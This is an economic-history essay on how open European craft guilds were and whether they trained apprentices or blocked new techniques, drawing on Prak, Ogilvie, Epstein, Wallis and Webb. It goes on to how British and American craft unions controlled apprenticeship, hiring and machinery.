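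### How closed were the guilds?

Many historians have held that guild masters reserved places for their sons and neighbours. Prak and colleagues tested this with records of more than 100,000 masters from 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices from 21, mostly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They counted how many entrants were members' children and how many came from the town itself. They reasoned that if membership brought large rents, masters would try to keep those rents in the family, so a guild made up mostly of outsiders was unlikely to be much of a monopoly.

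Most guilds recruited mainly outsiders. Members' children made up at least half of new masters in only one guild in seven, and less than a fifth in 40 per cent of guilds. Locals made up 44 per cent of new masters in the average guild, and about three guilds in five recruited most of their new masters from other places.

Which country's guilds look most closed depends on the measure. German guilds look the most closed by family, with members' children making up 44 per cent of new masters against 27 per cent in the Low Countries. The order reverses for birthplace, since locals were 38 per cent of new masters in the German guilds and 58 per cent in the Low Countries. However, the German birthplace figure comes from 33 guilds and the family figure from nine, including the weavers of Wildberg, a Black Forest town of at most 2,000 people, where over 90 per cent followed their fathers.

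Town size predicted guilds' openness better than any other factor Prak and colleagues examined. Large towns needed migrants to maintain their populations, and their guilds admitted more outsiders. The effect of guilds' political power was less certain. Where guilds had a formal share in town government, members' children made up 39 per cent of new masters, against 25 per cent elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect is clearer in Ghent, where the Habsburg government twice removed the guilds from power in the sixteenth century and each time forced them to become more accessible.

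The count of members' children leaves out people who married into a guild. In parts of Germany and France, a man could gain entry by marrying a master's daughter or widow, and in Hildesheim most new masters probably had a tie by blood or marriage. Prak and colleagues estimate that even allowing generously for marriage would raise the share with family ties only to about half in most towns. Sons also follow their fathers into trades without a guild's help. In nineteenth-century London and Barcelona, after the guilds had declined, around half of those who entered artisan trades followed their fathers.

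Ogilvie's evidence is mostly about people the guilds excluded. Very few guilds accepted women, though masters' widows could have a second-class membership. Most also excluded Jews, migrants, people born outside marriage, labourers, religious minorities and anyone who couldn't afford the fee. Membership usually required town citizenship, which fewer than half of a typical town's inhabitants held. Some guilds also capped their numbers. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the guilds allowed at most 20 master metal-engravers and 72 master clockmakers.

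The two accounts conflict on migrants. Prak and colleagues have the better evidence, because they counted who joined, while a rule shows only who was supposed to join. Citizenship may explain part of the conflict, since the count would include migrants who were able to become citizens and then joined a guild, but not poorer migrants who stayed labourers.

The rest of the disagreement is mostly about what to measure. Suppose a guild allows 20 masters and fills every vacancy with a stranger from another town. By Prak and colleagues' measures it is completely open, yet the town still has only 20 masters. A guild can also profit from a closed trade by selling places to strangers instead of favouring its members' sons. A fee of nine years' wages would collect in advance much of the extra income a newcomer would earn from the monopoly. So the weakest step in *Access to the Trade* is the inference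 from "many outsiders joined" to "the monopoly was worth little". Prak and colleagues partly allow for this by exempting guilds with strict quotas from their conclusion that the burden on consumers should have been modest.

Prak and colleagues also leave women out of the measure. Nearly every guild excluded women, so their absence doesn't help distinguish open guilds from closed ones. They also expect that a strong division of labour between the sexes would have existed without guilds. Leaving women out is sensible for comparing guilds, but less helpful for judging how closed guilds were overall, because it ignores half the population.

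Reforms give some idea of who was missing from the guild registers. When some Dutch towns forced their guilds to lower entry barriers in the 1750s, large numbers of poorer people, especially women, entered the trades. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of women and men applied for permission to practise occupations that guilds had controlled. Some had probably worked illegally before, and others may never have tried to enter a trade because they knew a guild would turn them away.

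The findings also depend on which towns were studied. Much of Ogilvie's own archival research concerns Württemberg, the German state that included Wildberg, and guilds there were unusually strong. Prak and colleagues cover far more places but few very small ones. They accept that most guilds may have been in small towns and fairly closed, even if most masters belonged to the larger, more open guilds of the cities. The evidence from both sides suggests that guilds were seldom dominated by a few families, but were often expensive to join and almost always closed to women.

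### English rules and English practice

England made apprenticeship a national requirement in 1563. The Statute of Artificers barred anyone from practising a craft then in use without first serving an apprenticeship of at least seven years, with a penalty of 40 shillings a month. For some occupations, it also barred apprentices whose parents lacked a minimum income from land, though officials seem to have rarely applied this rule. In certain trades, masters had to keep one journeyman for every three apprentices, and craft unions later demanded similar ratios.

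To learn whether apprentices really served their seven years, Minns and Wallis matched apprenticeship records from London and Bristol with tax lists from 1695 and 1696, which named the people living in each household. This gave them 1,091 pairs of apprentices and masters in London and 2,230 in Bristol. They checked whether each apprentice was living with his master when officials drew up the list.

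Many apprentices were absent for part of their terms. In London, about 70 per cent were present between the sixth and the twenty-fourth month, but fewer than 40 per cent were in the fourth year. In Bristol, most apprentices didn't move in with their masters until months after their terms officially began. Minns and Wallis estimate that 54 per cent of London apprentices and 57 per cent of Bristol apprentices completed their terms in some form, but only 35 per cent in London and 43 per cent in Bristol became freemen.

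The completion figures are rough, because a list made at one moment doesn't show whether an absence was temporary or permanent. Perhaps a tenth of apprentices died during their terms. Other absentees were travelling on their master's business or working for someone else. Of the London apprentices missing in 1695, 23 per cent later became freemen, although their masters were supposed to swear that they had served in full. Some came back for the final year, probably so that their masters could present them as having completed the term. In 1672 Bristol's mayor and aldermen complained that shoemakers were taking money to let apprentices leave and work where they liked, then making them free of the city when the seven years were up.

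Many of those who left for good seem to have had better prospects elsewhere. Bristol apprentices from outside the city were more likely to be missing if their fathers practised the same trade as their masters, presumably because they could take their new skills home to the family business. Minns and Wallis conclude that a flexible market for training operated despite the rigid rules. They think the rules still mattered, because advanced apprentices had the most to gain by leaving, but many stayed or returned for the legal benefits and better reputation that came with completion. Since some had left and come back, a completed indenture was weak proof that its owner had trained for seven years.

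By the early nineteenth century the courts had weakened the Statute. On 27 April 1814 Serjeant Onslow, a lawyer and member of Parliament, asked the House of Commons to repeal the apprenticeship requirement, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Judges had decided that a cook needed an apprenticeship but a gardener didn't. The Statute covered only trades that existed in 1563, and Onslow claimed that the most flourishing trades had arisen since then. He also worried about workers in declining trades. Gun-makers in Birmingham were losing their jobs as peace approached, and the law forbade them to move to another craft. A witness had told an earlier parliamentary inquiry that full enforcement would put nine-tenths of the workmen then employed out of work, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period.

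A committee had heard evidence the year before from tradesmen who wanted the law extended and enforced. Onslow remarked that every witness, even the pipe-makers, thought seven years hardly long enough to learn his trade. It's difficult to believe that so many different crafts took the same time to learn. Another member, Mr Rose, made a fairer argument on the tradesmen's behalf. They had paid premiums and served their terms under a law that promised them the exclusive right to their trades. *The Industrial Revolution* reports about 300,000 signatures against repeal and 2,000 in favour.

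Parliament nevertheless repealed the apprenticeship clauses through the *Apprentices Act 1814* of 18 July. The Act ended the national requirement but left the customs of London and similar local rules on apprentices in place.

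## Did guilds raise skill, and did they hold back new techniques?

Adam Smith thought that most crafts took much less time to learn than the seven years of an apprenticeship, and that long apprenticeships could therefore only serve to keep out competitors. Few economic historians questioned this until Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that guilds existed mainly to make training possible, and that new techniques spread as a by-product. Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected both claims, and she and Epstein were still arguing when he died in 2007.

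### The contract problem in training

Much craft skill is tacit. People who have it can't fully put it into words, so a learner has to watch and practise beside them. Mokyr (2018), in *The Economics of Apprenticeship*, explains why this made training hard to arrange. A contract couldn't specify what the master would teach, and a court couldn't easily tell whether he had taught it. The apprentice could promise to work for low wages once he was skilled, but by then he would have good reason to leave.

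In Epstein's account, a master loses money on an apprentice at first and recovers it later by paying him less than his work is worth. In an invented example of a four-year term, the apprentice's keep costs £6 a year, and the master's teaching time and spoiled materials cost another £4 a year for the first two years. The apprentice's work is worth £2 in the first year, then £6, £11 and £13. The master loses £8 in the first year and £4 in the second, then gains £5 and £7, so he breaks even at the end of the term.

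Now suppose a rival offers the apprentice a job after two years. His work in the third year is worth £11, so the rival can give him his keep and £4 in wages and still make £1. The master who trained him loses £12. A master who expects this will turn apprentices away or teach them less. He could ask the family for £12 in advance, but many families couldn't pay, and a dishonest master might take the money and use the boy as a servant.

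Epstein thinks guilds dealt with cheating by both apprentices and masters. Because every master in the trade had to belong, the guild could boycott or expel one who hired a runaway apprentice. Guilds also made rules about adequate training and found an apprentice a new master if the first one died. On this view, membership had to be compulsory because a master outside the guild could hire trained workers without sharing the cost of training them. Apprenticeships also lasted longer than the craft took to learn, on this view, because the apprentice's work in the later years repaid the master.

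Mokyr quotes a thirteenth-century contract from Arras that shows the same problem and another way to handle it. Ouede Ferconne placed her son Michael with a weaver for four years and pledged her house and goods for his conduct. She could buy him out of the last two years for 33 solidi (shillings), presumably about what the weaver expected to gain from Michael's work in that time. The contract is addressed to the town's aldermen and doesn't mention a guild.

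### Ogilvie's evidence from Württemberg

Ogilvie (2004), in *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital*, tested Epstein's argument on the weavers of worsted, a light woollen cloth, in the Black Forest district of Wildberg. The guild's account books survive for most years from 1598 to 1760. If the guild existed to provide training, it should have punished masters who didn't teach and turned away candidates who couldn't weave.

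The guild seems to have done little to enforce training or the standard of masterpieces. Ogilvie found 632 offences that the guild punished, and none was a master's failure to train his apprentice. Yet court records describe apprentices who ran away because their masters kept them at farm work and taught them nothing. In 1619–20 a journeyman named Hans Jeppler submitted a masterpiece with too little weft, the thread that runs across the cloth. The guild admitted him anyway, and within a year it caught him making a cloth that was too short.

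The widows are Ogilvie's best evidence. A master's widow could run his workshop even though the guild had never trained her. Between 1641 and 1755 widows made up 14 per cent of the working weavers in the town and about 11 per cent in the villages. Nearly a fifth of them had been married for six years or less, no longer than a man had to spend as an apprentice and journeyman. In 1717 no widow in the district employed an apprentice or a journeyman, so they weren't relying on trained men. Their cloth passed inspection and sold abroad, while the guild punished unmarried women for doing the same work.

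This is strong evidence that weavers didn't need guild training, but weaker evidence that they didn't need training at all. A weaver's widow had lived beside a loom for years and had probably learned by helping. Worsted weaving was also easy to learn, and presumably took less time to learn than clockmaking. In 1582 weavers in nearby Calw complained that peasants were selling worsteds after learning for "only a few weeks or months", and an eighteenth-century English observer thought an ordinary boy could learn weaving in six months.

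Ogilvie argues that the guild had its training rules because members gained from scarcity. The guild eventually barred masters, with few exceptions, from apprenticing anyone but their own sons, and the share of masters' sons among new masters in the town rose from 60 per cent in the early seventeenth century to about 90 per cent later. If the rule had been designed to spread the cost of training, the guild would have had little reason to exclude nearly all children except its members' own.

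She also compared Württemberg with other worsted regions. Tournai, in the southern Netherlands, granted mastership to all its weavers without examination in 1582 and moved from stagnation to boom. The West Riding of Yorkshire had almost no guild control and became the most successful worsted region in eighteenth-century Europe. A witness told a parliamentary inquiry in 1800 that nineteen out of twenty textile workers there had not served a regular apprenticeship. These cases show that an industry could flourish without guild training, but not that dropping it caused the success, because Yorkshire differed from the Black Forest in many other ways.

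### The exchange of 2008

Epstein's answer to Ogilvie and her reply appeared together in the *Economic History Review*. In *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, Epstein (2008) objected that Ogilvie had oversimplified the case for guilds, underestimated their role in England and the Low Countries, and wrongly presented Württemberg as typical. In *Rehabilitating the guilds*, Ogilvie (2008) answered that she had compared Württemberg with many industries elsewhere, and that many other crafts had guilds in some countries but did well without them in others. She also noted that Epstein had earlier argued that guilds encouraged invention directly, but now credited them only with helping to pass on knowledge through apprenticeship. The exchange ended with her reply, partly because Epstein died before he could respond.

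The fact that guilds lasted for more than five centuries doesn't show that they were useful. Epstein argued that they could hardly have lasted so long otherwise, but Ogilvie replied that an institution can last for centuries because it serves powerful people, even if it makes everyone else poorer. In Württemberg those people included the masters and the officials who backed them.

His complaint about typicality is partly right. Prak and colleagues' counts show that guilds in large towns were usually much more open than Wildberg's, and a study of one easily learned craft can't show whether goldsmiths needed guilds for training. But Wildberg's weavers' guild lasted more than 250 years in a craft that people could learn in months, which is evidence against the general claim that guilds arose and survived because crafts needed them for training.

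Ogilvie's main theoretical objection was that defenders of guilds treat them as too weak to enforce harmful rules, yet strong enough to enforce useful ones. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Epstein had given a reason why a guild might enforce one kind of rule and not the other. Its inspectors could find illegal workers in a shop, but they could judge a master's methods only from the finished product. A guild might therefore have controlled apprentices well and techniques badly. The London records can help to show whether guilds did control apprentices.

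### Apprentices who left early

Wallis (2007), in *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England*, looked for 166 London apprentices in the tax list of 1695 and found only 98 living with their masters. The share living with their masters fell from 74 per cent in the first year of the term to 38 per cent in the seventh. If masters made their profit in the last years, many never received it.

The sample is small, with only 13 apprentices in their seventh year, and Wallis estimates that 22 per cent of the missing apprentices had moved to another master. He still concludes that many left early. In 1920s England, by contrast, more than 90 per cent of apprentices completed their terms.

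Masters kept taking apprentices, although on Epstein's account losses on this scale should have persuaded them to stop. Wallis concludes that training can't have been so expensive at the start. Most apprentices began in their mid to late teens, already used to work, and were useful from the first week because they could clean, carry and mind the shop. They learned mostly by watching and practising, which cost the master little. In 1589 a London tiler's apprentice could earn his master 11d. a day, when a basic diet cost about 2½d.

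The table puts the two accounts side by side, again with invented numbers. Costs include the apprentice's keep.

| Year | Epstein: value of work | Epstein: master's costs | Epstein: running balance | Wallis: value of work | Wallis: master's costs | Wallis: running balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £10 | −£8 | £7 | £7 | £0 |
| 2 | £6 | £10 | −£12 | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| 3 | £11 | £6 | −£7 | £9 | £9 | £0 |
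| 4 | £13 | £6 | £0 | £10 | £10 | £0 |

With gradual training, an apprentice can leave at any time without loss to his master, so nobody has to stop him, but he learns more slowly. In the example, his work in the fourth year is worth £10, against £13 for an apprentice trained intensively at the start. Epstein had predicted that training would suffer if apprentices could leave freely, and Wallis agrees that it did. But he disagrees that guilds kept apprentices from leaving, since in London they evidently couldn't.

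Apprentices stayed longer when they had nowhere else to use their skills. The law confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and about 60 per cent of the apprentices in the Stationers' Company became freemen, compared with 45 per cent of London apprentices generally. A shoemaker's apprentice, by contrast, could set up in almost any village, and one of them, Benjamin Bangs, left after three years because he understood his business "pretty well".

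The length of apprenticeships also fits Wallis's account better than Epstein's. If the later years repaid the cost of teaching, crafts that were more expensive to teach should have had longer terms. Wallis finds that terms varied little between crafts of similar political influence in the same region, but a good deal between regions. They were seven years in England and often three to five elsewhere. Premiums could have covered some of the difference in teaching costs, because families who paid one often got a shorter term. But when English guilds weakened in the later eighteenth century, average terms fell from six or seven years to four across many trades. It seems unlikely that so many crafts became easier to learn at once.

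Wallis has since extended this work to the records of 750,000 apprentices. LSE's *How the model of apprenticeship helped to reshape the English economy* (2025) reports his view that apprenticeship was essentially a labour contract and that guilds were not central to it. In a review of Wallis's book *The Market for Skill*, Hyde adds that law courts and city officers did most of the policing. So the contract problem was real, but in England public courts did much of the enforcement that Epstein attributed to guilds.

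The book also shows that some masters trained many more apprentices than others. Fewer than 10 per cent trained more than five in a career, but the clockmaker Thomas Tompion trained 23, one of whom, George Graham, trained 16 himself. The masters who trained the most apprentices were usually rich and respected, so Wallis infers that the best masters did most of the teaching. That is plausible, but a rich master could also afford to feed more apprentices, whatever his skill.

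### Choosing among masters

Even if guilds did little to enforce contracts, they may have given learners a wider choice of teachers. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2017), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, built a mathematical model in which the young learn as apprentices from the old. In the model, families, clans, guilds and markets differ in who can learn from whom. An apprentice who can choose among many unrelated masters is more likely to find a good method, which he later teaches to others.

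Learners do better when they can compare several masters. Suppose a town has ten masters, and their methods yield one, two, three and so on up to ten pieces of work a day. A learner who trains under one of them at random can expect to make 5.5 pieces a day. If he trains under two and keeps the better method, he can expect 7.3, and with three, 8.25. Training under several relatives helps less, because cousins who learned from the same grandfather probably work in the same way. Comparing masters can't raise output above ten pieces a day, so lasting growth also needs somebody to invent new methods.

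The model predicts faster progress where people can learn from others outside their family. The published version, *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), uses this to explain why Europe pulled ahead of regions where knowledge stayed within extended families. It partly credits guilds and journeymanship, the years in which a trained worker took jobs with different masters. London fits the claim that Europeans learned outside the family, since Mokyr cites an estimate that relatives trained between 7 and 28 per cent of apprentices there. Wildberg also fits the prediction, because its guild confined almost all teaching to fathers and sons, and Ogilvie found its techniques backward.

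The comparison with clans would hold even if guilds were monopolies. A guild that charged high fees and limited places gave learners fewer masters to choose from, but perhaps still more than a clan did. The comparison is therefore much less useful for deciding between guilds and an open market in training. Ogilvie compares guilds with European industries that had weak guilds or none, so she and the three economists can both be right. London in the 1690s had guilds but looks much like an open market, because apprentices came from all over England and left when it suited them.

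### Bans and borrowed techniques

Guilds did block some inventions. Between 1619 and 1621 an Italian merchant came to the Black Forest at the prince's invitation to introduce French and Dutch ways of making worsteds. The guilds of weavers, dyers and merchants opposed him so fiercely that he left and refused every invitation to return. In 1775 the weavers' guilds and the merchants' association stopped a new textile workshop in the town of Nagold. In Flanders a weaver outside any guild invented molleton, a cheap cloth of wool and linen. The guilds of Lille tried to take the invention for themselves and, when that failed, to outlaw it. But by 1748 at least 2,000 people in the inventor's village were making it.

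Epstein gives examples of techniques that travelled with workers. In 1742 Vienna had more than 4,000 master artisans, and fewer than a quarter were natives of the city. In eighteenth-century France, fewer than a fifth of journeymen in the building, furnishing, clothing and food trades came from the towns where they worked. In 1459 masons from across central Europe met at Regensburg and agreed that nobody should charge money for teaching, which suggests that they meant to share what they knew. In the 1680s London's Weavers' Company let Huguenots, Protestant refugees from France, use their new techniques if they employed English weavers and joined the company.

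Most of this evidence is about people moving, so Epstein has to infer that techniques moved with them. That is reasonable, because masters often worried that journeymen would carry off their secrets. It is less clear that guilds were responsible. Ogilvie points out that farm servants moved about too, and that the Dutch were famously mobile although their guilds didn't require journeymen to travel. Württemberg's weavers had to travel for three years, but their guilds forbade foreign journeymen to settle, which kept out any techniques those journeymen might have taught.

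Around 1579, Danzig suppressed the ribbon loom, which was up to eight times as productive as a hand loom. An inventor patented it in Holland in 1604, and it had reached London by about 1614 despite protests from small masters and journeymen in the Weavers' Company. The ban would therefore look successful to a historian of Danzig but not to a historian of London. Across Europe as a whole, it delayed the loom by perhaps a few decades, though Danzig's weavers were harmed more.

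Lists of such cases can disprove the claims that guilds never innovated or never did harm, but they can't show which was more common. Bans are also more likely to appear in the records, because they produced petitions and court cases, while a weaver could quietly improve his loom without leaving any record. Some refusals may also have been sensible. Medieval clothmakers resisted the first fulling mills, machines for thickening cloth, because the mills damaged fine fabrics, and the resistance faded once the machines improved. Ogilvie asks why anyone would oppose an invention that didn't work, since its user would soon go out of business. One answer is that bad cloth sold under a town's name could hurt every weaver in the town.

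Governments also blocked inventions. In 1728 French state inspectors destroyed new cloth-finishing machinery that artisans in Languedoc had devised. In seventeenth-century Venice, officials repeatedly stopped craftsmen from cutting costs, because the city's merchant rulers wanted to protect its reputation for quality. Epstein uses cases like these to shift the blame from guilds to governments, and his argument seems good for Venice. In Württemberg, however, the guilds had asked the state for their powers.

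Measures of output avoid some of the problems with lists but have others. Epstein cites an estimate that labour productivity in fine woollens rose by about 240 per cent under guild control between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries, or roughly a third of one per cent a year. This is enough to show that guild industries did not stand still, but nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without guilds.

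A guild could also discourage new methods without banning anything. In the Black Forest, the weavers' guilds and the merchants negotiated a fixed price for each type of cloth, so a weaver who found a cheaper way to make it couldn't win customers by charging less. The guild seal covered only certain kinds of cloth, and a new kind could wait decades for approval. Caps on wool and yarn prices made good materials hard to get. A list of bans would omit inventions that nobody had reason to try under these rules, so Ogilvie's comparison between regions is better suited to detecting this effect. Leiden, which restricted or banned guilds in its textile trades, introduced at least 180 new types of worsted between 1580 and 1797. Epstein, however, counts the Dutch as a success for guilds, since most Dutch guilds dated from the boom years of the seventeenth century and the shipbuilders' guilds were among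 the innovators. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Dutch guilds differed so much between trades.

### When guilds trained well or changed their methods

Whether a guild accepted a new technique depended heavily on which of its members would gain from it. Epstein expected guilds to welcome inventions that made skill more valuable and to resist those that replaced it with machinery. The ribbon loom fits this prediction, since wealthier masters and merchants brought it into London against the wishes of members who had little except their skill. But the Black Forest guilds opposed new worsteds that needed more skill, partly because some weavers would have earned more than others. A better predictor may be whether the new method threatened the incomes of the members who controlled the guild.

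A guild could refuse a method for long only if a government kept competitors away. Town councils were more willing to do this in a slump, when they feared unrest or the loss of skilled workers. Dutch guilds began to restrict competition systematically only after the economy stagnated in the mid-seventeenth century, and they did so with the towns' approval. In 1723 the town council of Igualada, in Catalonia, instead made the weavers' guild admit clothiers without examination and leave technical matters to the clothiers. The town went on to sell its cloth in distant markets.

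Training seems to have worked best where the craft was hard to learn, the apprentice could leave a bad master, and someone other than the masters heard his complaint, as in London's better trades. Wildberg's weavers met none of these conditions well, because the craft was easy, almost all the apprentices were members' sons, and the guild never punished a master for failing to teach.

Epstein and Ogilvie come closest to agreeing about England after its Civil War of the 1640s. Epstein thought English guilds kept training people after losing much of the political backing they needed to enforce restrictions, and that this combination may have given England its technical lead over the Continent. Ogilvie and Wallis would give the guilds less credit for the training, but all three connect England's success with guilds that could no longer keep many people out. The evidence that weaker guilds caused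 this success is mostly based on timing. The English had long imported techniques from abroad, but around 1715 they began to worry about foreigners taking theirs.

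## How did early craft unions control training, hiring and methods?

Guild masters owned workshops and sold goods, while craft union members sold their labour to employers. Union members usually had no charter that legally barred outsiders from their trade. In England they could at first appeal to the Statute of Artificers. Their clubs campaigned hard to keep its apprenticeship clauses, but Parliament repealed them in 1814. After that, union members had to rely on refusing to work beside non-members.

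London's millwrights already controlled who could be hired in 1811, when William Fairbairn, later a well-known engineer, got a job at Rennie's works. The foreman told him that he couldn't start until the union accepted him. The union refused because he had no properly attested indentures, and he left London to look for work in a district without a union. Webb and Webb retell his story in *Industrial Democracy* (1897), a study of British unions that compared the unions' printed rules with what their members did.

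### Limits on learners and the closed shop

A union could limit the size of its trade with an apprenticeship ratio, a cap on the number of apprentices for each qualified worker. In 1893 the United Society of Boilermakers and Iron-shipbuilders agreed with nearly all of Britain's shipbuilders on two apprentices for every seven journeymen. The union had first asked for a ratio of one to five, which some employers thought would provide too few apprentices to keep up the trade. The felt hat makers had a ratio of one to five, and the pearl button makers insisted on one to ten.

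The effect of an apprentice ratio depends on how long the apprenticeship lasts. With the boilermakers' ratio of two apprentices to seven journeymen and a five-year term, a trade gains about 5.7 new journeymen a year for every hundred it has, if all the apprentices finish. With the button makers' ratio of one to ten and the same term, it gains two. If journeymen work for 30 years, about 3.3 in every hundred retire each year, so the first trade can grow while the second must shrink. The same calculation would apply to AI evaluators if a guild capped their trainees.

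C. P. Sanger made a fuller calculation in 1895, which Webb and Webb quote. If unions had applied their apprentice ratios strictly, 21 of them would have made their trades shrink. Another 23 would have made their trades grow more slowly than England's male population, and 43 would have let their trades grow at least as fast. Ratios were therefore not always a barrier, and Webb and Webb thought the boilermakers' ratio was fair.

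The minimum term gave employers something in return for teaching. Before he turned 18, a boilermaker's apprentice signed on for five years, often at half what he could have earned as a rivet boy, and the employer promised to teach him the trade. But Webb and Webb doubted that families had ever paid mainly for the teaching. Where a son could get the right to practise without an apprenticeship, he and his father were usually eager to skip it.

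Unions therefore had to check who had really served an apprenticeship. A society of Lancashire millwrights, which kept its old rules until 1855, would accept a man without indentures if he swore before two respectable witnesses that he had worked at the trade for at least five years. He paid between £3 10s. and £5 to join, and the member who proposed him owed a £5 fine if the claim proved false. The fine gave members a reason to be careful about whom they proposed, but the society was checking time served, not skill. The Britannia metal smiths of Sheffield had something closer to a guild's masterpiece. Before the trade accepted a boy, the men at his firm reported on his abilities, and if he was incompetent, a committee tried to find out why.

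A union's rejection mattered most in a closed shop, which hired only people who were already union members, because elsewhere a rejected candidate could still take the job. The boilermakers could boycott any apprentice who ran away, and nine-tenths of the employers had signed the agreement, so a young man could hardly enter iron shipbuilding in Britain except under its terms. Epstein had credited guilds with this kind of hold over apprentices, but Wallis found little sign of it in London. The boilermakers had this hold without a charter, although they needed the employers' help.

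### Rules about the work itself

Union members also had to follow rules about how they worked, some of which limited output. In 1893 the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, forbade members to work where the employer set machine operators a fixed task. In 1902 it recommended that its local branches set a "fair day's work" themselves. It dropped both in 1903 but still banned speed contests, which might have led employers to overestimate what an operator could do. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, found that such rules did nothing to stop operators from getting faster.

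Other rules set the number of workers for each machine or reserved tasks for members. In 1901 New York's stonecutters required five hand cutters for every stone-planing machine. British calico-printers kept their skill scarce inside the factory by forbidding their labourers to touch the long knife that controlled the amount of colour, or even to come in front of the machine. The carpet-weavers had a similar rule, to stop anyone but a registered apprentice from learning the work by doing it.

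The historian David Montgomery describes a more complete form of control at an iron-rolling mill in Columbus, Ohio, in the 1870s. The skilled workers negotiated a single price per ton with the company for each job. They decided among themselves how to share the money, how much iron to roll in a day, and how men would join and advance within the crew. Montgomery thought such control depended on craftsmen knowing more about the process than their employers did; an employer who couldn't run the mill without them had little choice but to let them organise the work.

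### Few unions could enforce their limits

By the 1890s most British unions had lost control of entry or had never had it. Webb and Webb counted about 1,490,000 union members. Around 900,000 belonged to unions with no apprenticeship rules, and another 500,000 to unions that had rules but admitted people who had never served an apprenticeship. Only 90,000 were in unions that enforced their rules, and most of those rules allowed enough recruits. The unions that restricted numbers had about 15,000 members, or one in a hundred of the total.

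The compositors, who set type for printers, show how a limit on apprentices could fail and also lower the standard of training. Their local unions required a seven-year apprenticeship and usually capped the number of apprentices at each firm, whatever its size. In Manchester, 12 large firms employed about 1,000 compositors, half the city's total, but could take only 60 apprentices between them. These firms were best able to teach the whole craft. When they needed more men, they had to hire people who had picked up some of the trade in small shops and country towns, where there was no union and often little teaching.

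If the unions refused to admit these men, a growing number of non-members would undercut them in negotiations, so nearly all the unions periodically let the "illegal men" in. From 1879 the London society admitted any compositor who found work at a firm that met union terms, and the provincial societies accepted its membership cards. Webb and Webb concluded that the rules had limited the proportion of compositors who were properly trained, but not the total number. Upholsterers in Manchester had a more sensible rule, which allowed large shops and those doing high-class work one apprentice for every three men, and small shops and those doing cheap work only one for every six.

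The engineers' rules were more reasonable than the compositors', but machines broke up the engineers' craft. An eighteenth-century millwright could work wood and metal, draw plans and calculate the power of a machine. By the 1890s, an engineering shop divided the same work among many machines, some simple enough for a boy to operate. A bright boy could move to slightly harder machines until he was a qualified turner or fitter, and the union could find no point at which to stop him. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers eventually admitted any man who had worked five years in an engineering shop and was earning the standard rate.

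In July 1897 the engineering employers locked out the society's members. The dispute began over an eight-hour day in London, but it was also about who would control the new machines. The union gave in the following January. Under the settlement, employers could hire non-members, take as many apprentices as they liked and choose whom to put on each machine. The employers' leader, Colonel Dyer of Armstrong's, had signed the boilermakers' agreement only four years earlier. Employers like him would evidently accept an apprentice ratio where they still needed fully trained craftsmen, but not where a machine let them hire someone cheaper.

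The shoemakers tried to limit the number of boys who weren't learning the trade. Factory owners had divided the work so that boys could do the simple parts, and one firm in Leicester had 21 boys to five men. The union asked for no more than one boy to every five men. The employers did not dispute the facts, but said the matter was none of the union's business. In August 1892 the umpire, Sir Henry James, set the limit at one boy to three men and allowed exceptions for cheap goods. He was convinced that the trade would otherwise replace skilled workers with people who could do only routine tasks. His ruling at least addressed that problem directly, whereas a cap on apprentices would have reduced the number of boys being taught.

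Limits lasted longest where skilled men worked in a group and could shut out a newcomer, as the boilermakers did. They also lasted where a small but indispensable group's wages were so small a part of the total cost that the employer didn't think the group worth fighting. New firms, new towns and new processes broke down most other limits. In 1912 Bray wrote in *Boy Labour and Apprenticeship* that the old apprenticeship system was "falling into disuse".

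A union could be strong without any of this. The cotton-spinners' union let each spinner have two assistants, which gave the trade about ten times as many learners as it needed. Anyone could become a spinner if an employer would trust him with the machines at the agreed piece rates. Union members still earned a relatively high 35 to 50 shillings a week for a whole generation. The union had a standard price for the work and made everyone who entered the trade join.

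Webb and Webb noticed, however, that the trades with the tightest limits tended to give the best training. The boilermakers and flint glass makers ran something like a monopoly but did teach their apprentices, while the open family trades of Sheffield promised almost no teaching. The compositors were an exception, and even the boilermakers' training seems to have been uneven. Webb and Webb also describe shipyard apprentices who mostly taught themselves by watching indifferent or even unfriendly workmen. They objected, too, that nobody could work out how much the public was paying for the training through protected trades' higher wages.

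### Why the printers kept the Linotype

Barnett compared what happened when machines entered several American trades with strong unions. One operator at a Linotype, a typesetting machine with a keyboard, could set as much type in an hour as four men working by hand. About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada by January 1904. Barnett calculated that they could do the work of some 36,000 hand compositors, allowing for shifts and shorter hours, but far fewer lost their jobs. At 15 offices in New York, for example, 293 machines had displaced 544 printers by 1895, or fewer than two each. Newspapers grew as typesetting became cheaper, and after 1897 the new demand more than made up for the work the machines saved.

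The Typographical Union accepted the machine but insisted that trained printers run it. Its branches accepted lower wages for printers who were learning to use it, and several of the larger branches bought or rented machines for members to practise on. The union also kept apprentices off the machines until the last weeks of their training, so that displaced men would have the first chance to work on them. By 1904, more than 92 per cent of machine operators in the places the union surveyed were members. Most operators worked eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked about ten. In the largest cities, operators' hourly pay was about 20 per cent higher than hand compositors' pay.

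Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, attributed this result to the union's strength. The economist John Commons agreed, and thought that without the union, employers would have used girls with three months' training. Barnett thought the machine itself mattered more. An operator's output depended directly on skill, and nearly everything a hand compositor knew was still useful. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up. Even offices without a union hired printers.

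The evidence from non-union offices is the best support for Barnett's view, since those employers could hire anyone. He also notes that women made up only about 5 per cent of machine operators but 15 per cent of all printers and compositors. This is weaker support, because the figures would be the same if the union had kept women off the machines. Barnett concedes that some newspapers probably gave the union control because they feared a boycott. Still, the union seems to have made the change much easier for its members by giving them time to learn the machine and show that they were worth their wages.

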